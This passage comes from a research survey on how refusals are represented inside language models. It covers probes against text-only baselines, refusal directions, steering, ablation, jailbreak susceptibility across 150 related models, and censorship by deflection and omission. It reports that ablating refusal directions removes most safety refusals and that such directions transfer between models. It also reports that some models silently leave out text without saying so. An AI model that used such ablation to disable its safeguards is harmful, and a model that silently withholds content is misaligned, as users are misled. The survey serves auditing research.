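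For the WildJailbreak test, Ashok and May had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests. A classifier that recognized malicious wording might therefore have predicted refusals as well without using any activations. A text-only baseline can test this. Researchers can also give two models identical prompts, so that differences in wording cannot account for one refusing when the other doesn't.

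### Probes compared with the prompt text

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used text-only baselines to study refusals caused by missing knowledge. Kazei asked small models 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei then trained probes on the last prompt token to distinguish the refusals from the wrong answers.

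All 147 refusals were responses to questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions name a year. Text features alone could identify such questions with about 95 percent accuracy, so a probe could score well just by detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best of four text classifiers. One used the words of the question, and the others used features such as its length, subject and expected difficulty.

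| Model | Questions | Probe's lead over the best text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Kazei's set | 7.4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Kazei's set, later events only | 9.6 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | Kazei's set | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Kazei's set | 2.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 18.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 25.4 points |

The leads are in percentage points of accuracy. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions, the probe's task was to distinguish refusals from all other replies.

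The 2.2-point lead is not evidence of an internal signal. It is within the variation between test folds, and choosing the best of 29 layers gives the probe a small advantage even if the activations contain no useful signal. Of the questions about later events that Llama didn't answer correctly, it refused 97.5 percent, so the activations could probably add little to a prediction based on the date. The other leads are substantial, but a stronger text classifier could narrow them, so they may overstate what the activations contribute.

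In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe worked best at the final layer, where it mostly detected the word the model was about to write. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff". A grey-box auditor might therefore get much of the same information from the first token's probabilities.

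Steering results support this reading. In a sample of 30 wrong answers, steering strongly along the direction made every reply open like a refusal, but only 30 percent ended as refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the activations produced about the same share of refusals. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers.

### From harmful requests to disclosures of suicidal thoughts

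Kazei's probes were trained on the same kind of refusal they were used to predict. *Risk and Refusal* uses a harder test, because it takes its refusal directions from requests unrelated to suicide and self-harm and applies them to disclosures about those subjects. The disclosures were 1,504 Reddit posts, 1,500 posts from a self-harm detection dataset and 243 posts from X.

A judge separated open refusals from softer avoidance, such as replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy. The first AUROC in each table cell is for open refusals, and the second is for open refusals and softer avoidance together. A dash means there were fewer than 20 cases.

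| Model | Reddit | Self-harm dataset | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – / – | 0.94 / 0.90 | – / – |
| gpt-oss-20b | – / 0.83 | – / 0.49 | – / – |

The two other models, MedGemma 1.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, avoided too few posts for any estimate. Of the six models studied, only Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B provide solid evidence that the direction predicts these refusals. On the self-harm dataset, the direction does no better than guessing for gpt-oss-20b. This result is based on 20 cases and has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the other models.

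Where both figures exist, the direction predicted open refusals better than it predicted the wider category, which also includes softer avoidance. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the direction also reduced open refusals more than the wider category. The researchers tested this on three sets of posts in which they had deliberately overrepresented refusals. Open refusals fell from 20–31 percent to below 1 percent, while the wider category fell from 35–40 percent to 10–19 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablation almost eliminated both open refusals and softer avoidance. Ablating a random direction had a much smaller effect in both models.

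The researchers had used the disclosure data in choosing the layer for Phi-4-mini. When they repeated the Reddit test at a layer chosen from generic requests alone, open refusals again disappeared.

Replies that engaged with a post could still be unsafe. After ablation, the share of replies with at least one risk, such as overlooked distress or inaccurate information, rose in five of the six model-dataset combinations. For Phi-4-mini on Reddit, it rose from 45 to 71 percent.

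The researchers also gave the models a response protocol written with clinicians, which reduced refusals and lowered the readings along the direction. To test whether the lower readings caused the drop in refusals, they subtracted the same amount from the activations without giving the protocol. In Phi-4-mini, this reduced total avoidance on Reddit from 35 to 15 percent, while a random shift of the same size reduced it only to 33 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, a random shift reduced open refusals almost as much as the real one, so the direction may not explain the protocol's effect there.

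These interventions show that the direction contributes to refusals of disclosures. They don't show how much of the AUROC depends on the model's activations. Posts that describe self-injury in detail may both resemble harmful requests and draw more refusals, so a classifier that used only the text of the posts might predict many of the same refusals.

### The same prompts in 150 models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared many models on identical prompts. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of text sources and filters. For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150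 models.

Each model gave 20 replies to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, about 9.6 million replies in all. Chang and colleagues correlated the models' refusal profiles and corrected for sampling noise with Spearman's formula.

| What two models share | Average correlation of refusal profiles |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run ("twins") | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
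| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

This order held for all 25 recipes. Models from two pretraining reruns that used the original run's seed correlated at only 0.844 on average with the original run's models and with each other, although the seed fixed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Small numerical differences during training were enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

A refusal profile identifies a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared one twin's profile from each of the 75 runs with 75 reference profiles, one per run, and the closest match was always the other twin. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, the match was correct 98 percent of the time. They identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 attempts, even with nearly all the prompts. The test always used the same safety training, so it does not show that a profile would identify a run after different fine-tuning.

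The differences also affect jailbreak benchmarks. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on a model and its twin in 67 percent of cases, but on a model and one from another run on the same data in only 27 percent of cases.

### How judge error affects the comparison

The judge, WildGuard, labeled 52.8 percent of the replies as non-refusals. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that WildGuard missed very few non-refusals but often labeled refusals as non-refusals. Only about 53 percent of the replies it labeled as non-refusals actually were non-refusals. After correction for these errors, the average non-refusal rate was 27.8 percent (95 percent interval, 23.0 to 32.4).

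An error that multiplies every rate by the same factor does not change a correlation. When Chang and colleagues corrected the rates separately for each source of prompts, the difference between twins and same-data pairs fell only from 0.173 to 0.168. However, twins often write nearly identical replies, so the judge could make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their similarity.

To check this, the two researchers labeled 1,200 replies from four models. Using their labels, the average correlation was 0.156 higher for twins than for same-data pairs, compared with 0.203 higher using WildGuard's labels on the same replies. These figures are not corrected for sampling noise, and the interval for the human labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294. The difference between twins and other pairs is probably real, but its size is less certain than the main results suggest.

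### Whether projections follow the same pattern

Chang and colleagues computed refusal directions for twelve models that shared one data recipe. The models came from three pretraining runs, each with four rounds of safety training. Ablating each model's direction at that model's best location raised the average non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26 to 94 percent.

The directions of twins had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, while directions from different runs were nearly orthogonal, as expected when the models' activations are not aligned. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models' activations and used it to transfer a direction from one model to the other. Ablating the transferred direction had, on average, 90 percent of the effect of ablating the receiving model's own direction. Ablating a direction transferred without the rotation had almost no effect.

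Each projection is a single number per prompt, so projections can be compared without a rotation. Chang and colleagues read them at layer 11 of 16, at the second-to-last token of the prompt. The projections of twins correlated at about 0.96 and those of same-data pairs at about 0.56. Projections show the same family pattern as refusals, but at this location the difference between twins and same-data pairs is more than twice as large as it is for refusals.

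The pattern alone is weak evidence that projections explain the refusals. At other layers and positions, the difference between twins and same-data pairs ranged from 0.02 to 0.86, and the largest differences occurred where projections were almost unrelated to refusals. Two pretraining runs can differ in many ways that never affect whether a model refuses.

The researchers therefore tested whether the difference between two models' projections on a prompt correlated with the difference between their refusal rates. Taking differences cancels out any feature of the text that affects both models equally. The correlation across prompts was 0.36 at layer 11, but an exploratory search found higher values at layer 13, at the last token of the prompt. The researchers preregistered that location and tested it on 72 new pairs from the other 24 recipes. The correlation there was 0.575, compared with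 0.306 at layer 11, so the model with the higher projection on a prompt tended to refuse it more often.

The researchers had also planned to compare the refusal direction with a harmfulness direction, read at the last token of the user's request. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, that token alone explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance in the harmfulness projections, probably because 84 percent of the harmful requests used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers dropped the comparison because the direction mostly reflected how a request ended.

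A prompt's last token explained 19 to 57 percent of the variance in the refusal projections at layer 13. To remove its influence, Chang and colleagues grouped the prompts by last token and subtracted each group's average from both the projections and the refusal rates. The correlation between the resulting differences was 0.580, almost the same as before. When they adjusted only the projections, it was 0.506. The last token therefore explains little of the link between projections and refusals.

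The projection might still predict refusal only because it is an early sign of the reply's first token. To test this, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the activations at layer 13 and computed a refusal score from the resulting token probabilities. Differences in this score correlated at 0.349 with differences in refusal, and controlling for it reduced the projection's correlation only from 0.575 to 0.528. But the score is an early estimate of the output, and the model's actual token probabilities might predict the differences better, so the test does not show how well a grey-box auditor could do.

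**Transplanting projections.** In a causal test, the researchers changed one model's projection on every prompt to match another model's. They first standardized the projections to account for their different scales. They then measured how far the edited model M′ had moved from the original model M toward the other model O:

closure = (r(M′, O) − r(M, O)) / (r(M, twin of M) − r(M, O))

Here r is the correlation between two refusal profiles. In a typical case, the edit raised the correlation with the other model from about 0.82 to 0.90, while twins correlate at about 0.984. The closure is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(0.984 − 0.82), or about 0.49. The average over twelve edits was 0.492, so a single number per prompt accounted for about half the distance. Assigning the same numbers to the wrong prompts gave a closure of −1.23, so the edited model's refusal profile became less like the other model's.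 Transplants at layer 11 had almost no effect on average. All these edits used one data recipe and 1-billion-parameter models.

### How much of the prediction depends on the model

The correlations in the main experiment allow a rough estimate of how much refusal depends on the prompt and how much on the model. If each refusal profile is the sum of independent parts and all profiles have the same variance, the correlation between two models' profiles is the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common.

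| Source of differences between prompts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all the models | 0.779 | 78% |
| Data recipe | 0.811 − 0.779 | 3% |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 − 0.811 | 17% |
| Order of the safety-training examples | 1 − 0.984 | 2% |

By this estimate, other models' refusal profiles could predict about 78 percent of the variance in refusal rates without access to the audited model. Much of this shared variance arises because some requests and jailbreak templates work better than others against every model. When Chang and colleagues subtracted these general effects on a subset of the prompts, the correlation between models from different recipes fell to 0.37, while the correlation between twins stayed near 0.95.

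The 78 percent reflects the architecture and safety data that the 150 models share, as well as the text. Their profiles had an average correlation of only 0.64 with that of OLMo 2 1B, a separately developed model with similar safety training. A text classifier trained on the audited model's own replies, like Kazei's, might also predict part of the remaining 22 percent by learning some of that model's peculiarities.

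In each of the twelve models, the correlation between projections at layer 11 and refusal rates was between 0.55 and 0.78. The refusal profile of a model from another run on the same data predicted refusal rates better, with average correlations between 0.79 and 0.83. A high correlation between projections and refusals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that white-box access has revealed anything specific to the audited model.

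The test of differences between models isolates that contribution better. About 19 percent of the variance is not shared between two models trained on the same data. The projection at layer 13 has a correlation of 0.575, so it accounts for about a third of that 19 percent (0.575² = 0.33), or about 6 percent of the total variance. This internal signal is real, but much smaller than the share of variance that other models' refusals could predict. The projection uses only one direction, and a probe that uses more of the activation might recover more.

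## Whether types of refusal match directions in activation space

Researchers usually look for types of refusal in a model's activations by grouping prompts into existing categories, such as those of a benchmark, then computing a direction for each group and comparing the directions. The directions will almost certainly differ somewhat, because prompts in different groups also differ in subject and wording. It is harder to show that the model refuses them in different ways.

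### Eleven categories of prompts

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven categories of prompts from four public collections. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern abilities the model lacks: "unsupported" requests, such as transcribing a recording, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. The next two are incomplete requests and indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer. The last category comes from XSTest. Joad and colleagues call it over-refusal, but its direction compares XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, so it is closer to a seventh safety category.

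Each category's direction was the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the main model studied, the activations came from layer 20 of 42, just before the reply begins. Cosine similarities between the eleven directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Hierarchical clustering put the seven safety directions in one group and the remaining four in another. The published cosines average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the two.

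Sampling noise does not explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples of 32 prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The hate speech category had only 47 usable prompts, so its samples overlapped heavily, but the directions from larger categories were just as stable.

The two clusters match the type of refusal better than they match the source of the prompts. Their adjusted Rand index is 0.63 against the study's four types (safety, missing ability, missing information and over-refusal) and 0.30 against the four prompt collections. But the source still seems to matter. For nine of the directions, the prompts to decline came from CoCoNot and SorryBench and the benign ones came from WildGuardMix, so these directions may partly represent differences between collections. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions each use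 a single collection, and their average cosines with the four non-safety directions are 0.24 and 0.12. For the other five safety directions, the averages are 0.43 to 0.64. The highest is for the direction from CoCoNot's safety prompts, and CoCoNot also supplied all four non-safety categories.

### Steering changes the stated reason

If the directions controlled different types of refusal, steering along each one might make a model refuse different prompts. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the model normally refused half of each set. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the benign ones, whichever direction they added. Refusal rates this high cannot show whether the directions differ, so the intermediate strengths are more informative.

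At strength 30, the non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 percent of the benign prompts, and the safety directions made it refuse 56 to 82 percent. But the trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals was much the same. With the humanizing direction at strength 60, Gemma refused all the harmful prompts and 66 percent of the benign ones. With the crime direction at strength 30, it refused 98 percent of the harmful prompts and 66 percent of the benign ones. The directions therefore differ more in how strongly they induce refusal than in how well they limit it to harmful prompts, although Gemma may have refused different prompts under each direction.

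The wording of the refusals differed more. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, and had a language model classify the reasons the steered model gave. The table shows the most common result for the four non-safety directions.

| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
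| Unsupported | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Indeterminate | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |

The stated reason follows the direction closely in Gemma but only partly in the other two models. The seven safety directions mostly produced safety reasons in all three models, but models tend to give such reasons for harmful prompts anyway.

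A behavioral map that groups refusals by stated reason would put the same harmful prompt in different groups depending on how Gemma is steered, even though the model refuses it every time.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect at several strengths. They asked Gemma ten questions about its system prompt and hidden instructions, which it normally avoids by describing itself or pleading confidentiality. Adding a direction computed from harmful prompts raised the frequency of phrases about harm from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens. Random directions of the same size gave between 1.1 and 2.2. Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of the questions, but now because answering might hurt someone, according to its replies. The phrases counted as being about harm include "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects a shift to stock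 wording.

The reverse intervention had a weaker effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful prompts raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" only from 0.2 to 2.8 per hundred tokens. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful direction encodes both the kind of request and the language of the refusal, while the direction for questions about the model mostly encodes the kind of request.

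### Ablation gives a less tidy picture

Joad and colleagues also ablated a single safety direction and tested the models on 47 prompts per category that Gemma normally refuses. After the ablation, Gemma refused at most 15 percent of the prompts in each safety category, but 34 to 45 percent in the non-safety categories. More than half of the non-safety refusals therefore also depended on the safety direction, while the rest must have depended on something else.

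The other models fit this pattern less well. After ablation, Llama still refused 43 percent of CoCoNot's safety prompts but only 11 percent of the incomplete requests. Qwen's refusal rates on the non-safety prompts ranged from 15 to 47 percent. The researchers had chosen the prompts based on Gemma's behavior, so it is unclear how many of them Llama and Qwen refused before ablation.

The judge, WildGuard, matched human annotators on 96 percent of a set of XSTest replies where the humans agreed with each other. The humans were divided on replies that asked for clarification or stated an inability before offering partial help, and WildGuard often labeled these as refusals. Asking for clarification is a sensible reply to an incomplete prompt, so some of the surviving "refusals" may not be refusals.

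For the reverse test, the researchers checked whether ablating a non-safety direction stops mainly non-safety refusals. They ablated each of the eleven directions in turn and tested the models on a common set of prompts. In Gemma, none of the four non-safety directions stopped more than 5 percent of the non-safety refusals. These directions can induce refusals and change their wording, but the model can refuse without them.

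In Llama, the same four directions stopped 27 to 50 percent of non-safety refusals and only 6 to 8 percent of safety refusals. The safety directions stopped a similar share of the non-safety refusals, 24 to 52 percent. Every direction had more effect on the non-safety prompts, so the difference comes at least partly from the prompts and does not by itself show that the four directions are selective.

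Joad and colleagues argue that the types of refusal share a common component, because a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals in the three models. In their detailed results, however, the 87 percent for Qwen comes from a direction computed from WildGuardMix alone, and the figures for Llama and Gemma come from the best of five samples of short questions that the model had refused tersely. The direction from the plain mixture stopped 35 to 46 percent on average. In Gemma, one direction computed from WildGuardMix prompts stopped 2 percent of refusals and another stopped 76 percent. The choice of prompts within one collection thus mattered more than most differences between types.

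The more effective of those two directions stopped 96 percent of Gemma's safety refusals but only 25 percent of its other refusals. The study found no direction in Gemma that stopped non-safety refusals while leaving most safety refusals in place.

Khindkar and Povarova came closer to reducing each of two types of refusal without affecting the other, by ablating SAE latents. Ablating the 250 latents most associated with harmful prompts reduced refusals of those prompts from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 percent. Ablating the 250 latents associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35 percent, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only to 95 percent. These rates come from phrase matching on at most 20 prompts of each type.

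Using a language-model judge gave different results for the questions about the model. After ablation, open refusals fell from 65 to 40 percent of replies, deflections rose from 35 to 50 percent, and only 10 percent of replies did neither. More deflections offset most of the drop in refusals, so an auditor who counted only refusals would overestimate how much more the model disclosed.

### Shared and specialized latents

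To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues ranked SAE latents for each category by comparing how often each latent was active on refused harmful prompts and on answered benign ones. Steering along the average direction of the top ten latents increased both wanted and unwanted refusals, as the ordinary directions had, while random latents had much weaker effects.

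They then compared the top 1,000 of the 16,384 latents in each category. They report that 893 latents at layer 20 appear in all eleven lists, but the number can be at most 767, because their pairwise counts include two lists that share only that many. The overlap is still large, since two random lists would share about 61. Each list has between 1 and 87 latents that appear in no other.

Such long lists may make the categories seem to have more in common than they do. The layer-20 SAE that Khindkar and Povarova used for the same model has only about 91 active latents per token, so many of the 1,000 latents in each list may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. If hundreds of them were tied at zero, the lists could overlap because of how the software breaks ties.

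The lists suggest a division between shared and specialized latents, but this evidence depends on names that GPT-4 gave the latents based on the 20 prompts that most activated each one. Some latents seemed to represent harmful or prohibited content in general, while others seemed specific to harassment, predictions of the future, or unsupported media. The names also changed with the prompts GPT-4 was given. It described one latent as a response to missing or external material when given prompts from all the collections, to malware and the exposure of private details when given crime prompts, and to requests to translate or transcribe attachments when given unsupported requests. A latent that appears in every category's list may therefore represent something general, such as a demand for a specific product, that no single name captures.

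### Topic, harmfulness or refusal?

Differences in subject matter could account for the whole geometry. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt without showing it the refusal category. The labels covered 18 subjects, none making up more than 12 percent of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all eleven refusal categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten. The categories therefore don't simply correspond to subjects, though they may contain different proportions of each.

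In a stronger test, a language model rewrote the 32 prompts used to build a direction so that they kept their subject but invited another type of refusal. The researchers then rebuilt the direction from the new prompts and steered Gemma along it on 50 harmful prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of replies citing inability from 6 without steering to 26. Rewriting them as unclear requests or requests for unsupported media produced no such increase. Three rewrites that turned other types of prompts into safety prompts raised the number of replies citing safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

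Those three results look stronger when compared with results from the original directions. Directions from the original non-safety prompts made Gemma cite inability or an unclear request in 76 to 100 percent of its refusals. With directions from the rewritten prompts, Gemma gave safety reasons in 60 to 66 percent of its replies. The two experiments used different test prompts, but the contrast suggests that a direction can change considerably while the subject stays the same. However, rewriting a prompt also changes what the user wants, so the directions could still reflect the kind of request rather than the kind of refusal.

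Another experiment by Joad and colleagues makes this more plausible. They computed a direction by comparing refused and answered benign prompts, so that harmfulness could not explain the difference. Its cosine with the usual direction, which compares refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones, was only about 0.10. Directions for benign refusals were less stable, with an average cosine of 0.77 between samples from the same data and about 0.15 between datasets. Even so, the researchers conclude that the usual direction mostly represents the contrast between harmful and benign requests. That conflicts with the finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that, once the model has read the template tokens, its activations group by whether it refuses. Joad and colleagues took their measurements at that same point.

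### Starting from clusters of text embeddings

The search for refusal directions can also start from a black-box auditor's own clusters. In an informal experiment on the Qwen3 models, a researcher merged 1,271 harmful prompts from five public collections and grouped them by their text embeddings into 74 clusters. A language model named the clusters and produced harmless prompts to contrast with them. The researcher then computed a difference in means for each cluster and found cosines of around 0.3 between the resulting directions. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, ablating several directions suppressed refusals, but ablating one was not enough.

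The clusters contained about 17 prompts on average, so their directions are noisier than those of Joad and colleagues. But if 32 prompts give a cosine of 0.98 between repeated samples, 17 prompts with the same amount of variation would give about 0.96. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for cosines as low as 0.3.

The experiment shows that prompts with different text embeddings can yield different directions and that these directions together affect refusal. It cannot show that the model divides its refusals into the same 74 groups, because the text clusters determined which activations were averaged. Any sensible grouping by subject would probably have produced distinct directions, since harmless counterparts cancel the effect of subject only if they closely match the harmful prompts.

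A test of whether the two maps match must be able to show that they don't. A researcher could cluster the activations without using the text clusters and compare the two groupings, or check whether ablating a cluster's direction affects held-out prompts from that cluster more than prompts from others. If ablating one cluster's direction reduced refusals equally in all clusters, cosines of 0.3 between the directions would not be evidence of separate types of refusal.

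### Missing knowledge and safety

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* uses matched sets of four prompts to reduce differences in subject and wording. One set contains requests for help finding the phone numbers of an invented character in a novel, a person in the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress, and the building's management office. Models should refuse the first request because the number does not exist and the second for privacy, but answer the other two, which serve as controls. The researchers started with 600 candidate pairs of refused prompts and ended with 213 complete sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Three of the models were standard versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the other three had extra training in both kinds of refusal.

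For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on the controls from the mean on the refused prompts. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. It was 0.71 for the standard Gemma 2 9B, well above the 0.42 that Joad and colleagues found on average between safety and non-safety directions in the same model. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different refusal types and chose layers differently. But the gap is what one would expect if unmatched prompts make types of refusal look more distinct than they are.

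The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between them. This is not additional evidence, because it follows from the cosine c:

projection = √((1 + c)/2)

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92. Even two orthogonal directions would each have a projection of 0.71 onto the direction halfway between them.

Matching may also have made the two kinds of refusal more alike. The knowledge prompts cover the same sensitive subjects as the safety prompts, including personal data, fraud and self-harm. A model may refuse to give an invented person's phone number partly because it treats phone numbers as private. The researchers checked that the models refused these prompts, but they assigned the labels "knowledge" and "safety" according to how they wrote the prompts, not why each model refused.

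Linear probes were trained to separate refused prompts from controls for one kind of refusal, then tested on the other kind. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Accuracy in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety | Knowledge | 0.81–0.86 |
| Knowledge | Safety | 0.58–0.63 |

A safety probe worked about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but a knowledge probe was only slightly better than guessing on safety refusals. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen3.5, it also appeared on a separate set of 125 matched examples derived from XSTest. The researchers propose that safety refusals rely mostly on a mechanism shared by both types, while knowledge refusals also depend on features of their own.

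A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that knowledge probes detect unfamiliar names. Most knowledge prompts mention something invented and their controls mention something real, so a probe could separate them that way, which would not help it with safety prompts. The asymmetry is already present in the early layers, which fits a difference in the text better than a difference in how the model produces refusals. A misplaced threshold could also lower a knowledge probe's accuracy on safety prompts even if the probe ranked them fairly well. A text-only classifier and the AUROC would help distinguish these explanations.

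The part of the knowledge-refusal direction that is not shared with safety refusals becomes prominent only in the last few layers. The researchers converted the final-layer directions into scores for vocabulary tokens. The shared direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated "based" and "presently" on the knowledge side from "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. The researchers describe the model as first committing to refusing and later specifying the grounds.

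The data fit this account but do not establish the order of events. The researchers did not correct the late difference for vector length, which typically grows from layer to layer, so some of the increase may reflect length alone. Kazei also found that activations near the output largely represent the next words, so token probabilities might reveal some of the same distinction.

The shared part may also make it hard to induce only one kind of refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images and should decline when an image does not contain the answer. Adding a direction computed from the models' own refusals increased evidence-based refusals in most conditions, but also produced generic refusals and made the models answer some questions they had refused. As one control for topic, the researchers shuffled the labels within each category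 of question before computing the direction.

### Groupings that survive a change of method

Strong causal evidence supports the division between refusals that come from safety training and refusals that follow an instruction. When Wang, Miehling and colleagues ablated the directions that control ordinary safety refusals, this had little effect on refusals when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. An auditor without access to activations can find the same division by changing the instructions, if the service allows it. A hidden system prompt would make this much harder.

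Safety and non-safety refusals also remain distinct under several methods. Their directions form separate clusters, steering along them can make a model give different reasons for refusing, and ablation can remove most safety refusals in Gemma while leaving many non-safety refusals intact. But the two groups share much of what controls refusal, so they are better described as overlapping mechanisms than as separate ones. The evidence for selective ablation also comes mostly from one model.

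The finer categories of refusal match distinct directions less well. Hate speech and crime are easy to tell apart in a behavioral map based on text embeddings, but their directions have a cosine of 0.92, and steering along either one mostly produces safety reasons. Humanizing, unsupported and indeterminate requests can also be told apart by behavior, but in Gemma, steering along their directions nearly always produces the same claim of inability. Differences between topics may be clearer at the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies with the category of risk. Those differences would be in how the model represents requests, and need not affect how it refuses them.

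Refusals grouped by stated reason match the internal directions only in a limited sense. Intervening on these directions can change the reason a model gives, especially in Gemma, but the model often refuses either way. The stated reason is therefore much better evidence about the late stages that shape the reply than about what triggered the refusal. Labels for the reason are also uncertain, because human annotators often disagreed about them in the study by von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues.

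Developers can train a model so that its types of refusal match directions more closely. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained a model to begin each refusal with a special token for its category. Suppressing one category's token then reduced refusals mainly in that category. Khindkar and Povarova cite later work in which fine-tuning with such tokens also produced separable directions in the activations. In a model trained this way, a match between categories and directions would come partly from the training, so it would not show that other models organize their refusals the same way.

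## Political censorship and avoidance without refusal

A map of refusals leaves out deflections, omissions and slanted answers. Unlike an open refusal, these may give the user no sign that the model has withheld something. Political questions put to Chinese models are a good test case for these forms of avoidance. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Many of the politically sensitive events are also well documented, so researchers can check replies against the facts and ask parallel questions about other countries.

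### Measuring deflection and omission

Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as criticizing a policy or organizing a petition. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, which were Chinese, foreign or fictional. Four models from Chinese developers refused 86 percent of the English requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in a fictional place. The setting must therefore account for the difference. Four American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

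When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese developers' models, the gap in refusal rates between China and the foreign country shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But deflections, such as pointing the user to official channels, rose from 2.2 percent of political replies in English to 23 percent in Chinese, so counting only refusals could make these models look more permissive in Chinese than they are. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, though not to its English size. Two language models coded the replies, and the Chinese coding is still preliminary.

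Omission is harder to measure, because the auditor has to know what a reply should have included. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* uses other models as the standard. The researchers asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and collected 156,486 replies, of which 3.3 percent were refusals. Another model recorded whether each reply credited or accused the person under a list of norms, such as human rights and international crimes. If at least 80 percent of the models made a particular accusation and one model did not, that counted as an omission.

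By this measure, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but omitted a lot, so counting only refusals would make it look open. The evidence is thin. In English, the models' replies agreed on an accusation of a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so a single figure changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan's replies are also shorter than most, so they leave more out whatever the subject. The method also cannot detect an omission that most models share, because its standard is what most models' replies include.

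The auditor avoids these problems when the exact correct reply is known. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* asked models to repeat a text, so any missing passage is visible. DeepSeek sometimes returned a neutral summary without saying that it had not repeated the text. Other replies, most often from GPT-5, repeated the text but left out the problematic parts, so silent avoidance is not limited to Chinese models or to questions about China.

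### Whether models recognize sensitive topics

A model that avoids a subject may still represent it internally. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) distinguishes detection, in which the activations come to encode that a topic is sensitive, from routing, the learned process that turns this into a refusal, a slanted answer or an accurate one. The study covers nine open-weight models, eight from the Chinese developers Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and OpenBMB, and one from Microsoft (Phi-4-mini).

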